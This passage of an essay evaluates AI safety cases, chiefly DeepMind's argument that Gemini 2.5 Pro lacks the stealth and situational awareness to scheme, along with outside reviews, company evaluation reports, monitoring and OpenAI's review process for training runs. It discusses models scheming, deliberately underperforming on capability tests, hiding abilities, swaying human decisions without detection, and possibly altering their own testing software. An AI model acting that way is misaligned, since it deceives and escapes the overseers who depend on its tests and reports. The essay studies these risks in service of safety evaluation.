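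The lack of an argument for behavioural tests as a method is the most serious of the six, because DeepMind couldn't fix it by adding more tests. It would have to explain why a model that fails these challenges couldn't scheme successfully in a real deployment. The natural check is to run the challenges on a model known to be able to cause severe harm by scheming. Nobody has such a model, and building one would create the danger the tests are meant to rule out. Testers can train models to commit sabotage, as Anthropic did for its audit, but those models are only as skilled as current models.

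The reviewers' verdict on the evidence is milder than their six objections. They judged that the evidence gave "moderate" support to claims about how Gemini 2.5 Pro performed on the tests, and "weak" support to claims that the model lacked the stealth or awareness that matters in deployment. They chose not to publish numerical probabilities, because these would have been too subjective.

### What the review grants, and what DeepMind could answer

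The reviewers call the argument clear and the evaluations thoughtful, and praise DeepMind for making the evaluations public. DeepMind argued from the model's inability, which avoided the harder task of proving that the model's goals were good. It was also unusually open about the weaknesses of its case. The review lists 20 defeaters and marks ten that DeepMind had already noted, including the possibility that overseers trust AI more than they trust people.

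DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. Its best defence is probably that the reviewers held a research paper to the standard of a deployment decision. They did apply that standard, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release. But DeepMind cited the paper in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it wrote in *Gemini 2.5* that the model had not reached certain thresholds and was "therefore unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". Because DeepMind published that inference, it has to defend it, whatever the paper's original purpose.

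DeepMind's acknowledgement of the defeaters doesn't settle them either. The company called them important but said the case would hold in the near future, without estimating the risk they left or explaining why it was acceptable.

### A smaller claim with its assumptions stated

If DeepMind treated its tests as a floor, it could keep all the evidence but would have to change the main claim of its safety case. The tests support saying, for example, that the 03-25 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro failed eight of 11 awareness challenges in all 50 attempts at each, with the tools and instructions the testers provided. DeepMind applied its verdict to later versions too, up to 06-17, so it also had to assume that further development hadn't added the missing abilities.

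The successes would matter more under this reading, because they are firmer evidence than the failures. If DeepMind had announced in advance that human-level performance on any stealth challenge would require extra safeguards, the same results would have triggered that requirement.

Any conclusion beyond what happened in the tests depends on assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require developers to publish these assumptions and justify them, and to have outside experts review the justifications. For a model that already exists, they name three:

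| Assumption | For misuse by people | For a model acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The testers considered every important way to cause harm | Possibly justifiable, though difficult for hostile states | Much harder, because a model may notice ways that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous ones | Possibly justifiable with enough expertise | Unclear how to justify, because a model may succeed by inhuman methods |
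| The testers brought out the model's full ability | Possibly justifiable if testers have better access than attackers | Unclear how to justify |

DeepMind's case is about a model acting on its own, so it depends on the assumptions that are hardest to justify.

Developers who use today's tests to predict what future models will be able to do need even more assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart list seven, among them that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability, and early enough for someone to act on them. If each assumption independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all seven were true would be about 48%. DeepMind relies on such a prediction when it uses alert thresholds for early warning. The reviewers add that developers are working to improve models' planning and awareness of context because these abilities make models more useful.

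Barnett and Thiergart would halt development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions very probably hold. They present their proposal as a practical step towards transparency, but they say nobody can currently justify some of the assumptions about autonomous models. A regulator who applied the rule strictly would therefore stop the development of any model that might be dangerous when acting on its own. People who reject that consequence can still accept Barnett and Thiergart's weaker rule that a developer who can't justify the assumptions shouldn't infer anything about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests.

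### Reports that leave out the reasoning

Companies have often failed to meet even the weaker rule. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published about their models in mid-2025. The companies reported scores and a conclusion, but usually didn't explain how the scores led to the conclusion.

OpenAI, for example, said that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological weapons. On three of the four biology tests it reported, its model o3 matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI didn't explain why it thought o3 hadn't yet reached that point, or what score would have changed its mind. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it couldn't rule out as dangerous, but a less capable model could still be dangerous.

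How a company counts attempts can also change a model's score. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of automated AI research, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

DeepMind's technical report on Gemini 2.5 contains another example. One of DeepMind's critical capability levels (CCLs) is a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI development. In the text, DeepMind says the answer to whether the model reached it is "Likely no", but that it doesn't yet have dedicated evaluations for this CCL. It infers the answer from a test for a different one. The summary table lists only "CCL not reached", which a reader would take for a clean result, although nobody had run a test designed for that threshold.

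Some later reports explain their judgements better. When Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 was below its threshold for novel weapons, it gave the specialists' reasons. Explaining a judgement takes a company little work compared with running better tests, and it gives outsiders reasons they can dispute.

### Which other evidence could support the claim

If test results support only a small claim, a developer needs other evidence for the larger one. The reviewers say engineers normally combine testing with formal analysis, the reasons behind the design, operating experience, checks on how the developer works, and independent assessment. They also suggest looking inside the model.

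Evidence from design makes an aircraft engine trustworthy. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not because test planes don't crash. When engineers test an engine by firing birds at it, they already have reasons to expect it to survive. AI developers have few such reasons. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody builds specific abilities into a model, so developers learn what it can do by testing it. A developer can remove material about weapons from the training data, as Feakins and colleagues suggest, but then has to test whether the model can still help with weapons.

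Checks on the developer's working methods can establish that the tested version of the model is the one in use, that nobody tampered with the testing software, and that the safety team can stop a release. The reviewers note that a model used inside the company might be able to alter that software. Good records can remove these doubts, but a carefully run company can still train a dangerous model.

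Evidence about oversight is more promising because it doesn't require anyone to know the limits of the model's abilities. Testers can plant sabotage and count how often the monitors catch it. Like other behavioural tests, this can miss things that a real schemer may try. But the developer can improve the monitors, limit what the model can reach and test again, without relying on the model being weak. DeepMind's results suggest that this would take a lot of work. According to the reviewers, models in its experiments swayed human decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection.

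Methods that examine a model's internal activity could in principle distinguish a model that can't do something from one that won't, but they would need their own positive controls. Even the best tool in AuditBench exposed a hidden behaviour in only 58% of attempts. Operating experience is good evidence about common failures but poor evidence about a model that waits for a rare opportunity.

Independent assessment can show that the existing facts about the model don't support the conclusion, though it adds no new facts. It is also slow. DeepMind limited its case to immediate successors within four months, and the review took three months, so at that pace a case that passed review would be valid for about one more month.

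None of this evidence is clearly stronger than a good capability test, but the different kinds are worth combining because they can fail for different reasons. For example, a model that hides its abilities can score misleadingly low on a capability test but still lack access to the systems it would need for an attack.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Most AI safety cases are about deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI proposed starting earlier, by requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star". It says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

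卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes how OpenAI's safety review of training runs is meant to work. The safety case documents cover the training meant to align the model, the isolation of its environment, and monitoring. A colleague then writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to be ready to pause every affected run.

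The dissenting report is an organised search for defeaters. The veto works as a floor because a run needs more than one approval to start, and one unresolved objection is enough to stop it. The weakness is that the people with vetoes work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI also plans to give auditors enough access to check the arguments, which would help if the auditors are independent and can publish their disagreements.

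### Whether safety engineering suits AI

Some critics think developers should do without safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Greenblatt argues that writing them is bad for people's thinking and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for support and overlook doubts. Safety engineers call this danger "paper safety", where the document becomes a formality for approving whatever the company has already decided.

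Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers should follow engineering practice more closely. In their view, the researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of the method. An engineer begins a safety case before building the system, identifies hazards, decides how much risk is acceptable, and revises the case until the system goes out of use. A typical AI safety case begins when the model is finished and treats the fact that nobody has found a serious problem as proof that the model is safe.

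They add that the main reason to borrow safety cases is their record in other industries, and that this reason disappears if AI developers borrow the name without the techniques. The same objection applies to their own remedy, because safety cases have worked where engineers understood why the system behaved as it did. AI developers could adopt every procedure and still lack that understanding, in which case the record of nuclear plants and aircraft would be little evidence of how well the procedures work for AI.

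The engineers' standard would also be very demanding. The reviewers hold that nobody can accept the remaining risk while a safety case has unaddressed defeaters. Probably no current frontier model could meet that standard for scheming, since nobody can rule out deliberate underperformance. Developers may see this as proof that the standard doesn't suit AI, but it could equally mean that the models aren't ready for the uses in question, as an engineer would conclude about a reactor that didn't meet the standard.

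A safety case can still be useful if people read the case itself as a floor. A serious defeater that nobody can answer is a reason to stop before an irreversible step, or to limit the model's access until someone answers it. If reviewers find no such defeater, they have removed one more reason against going ahead. How much this should count depends on who searched, for how long, and with what access to the model.
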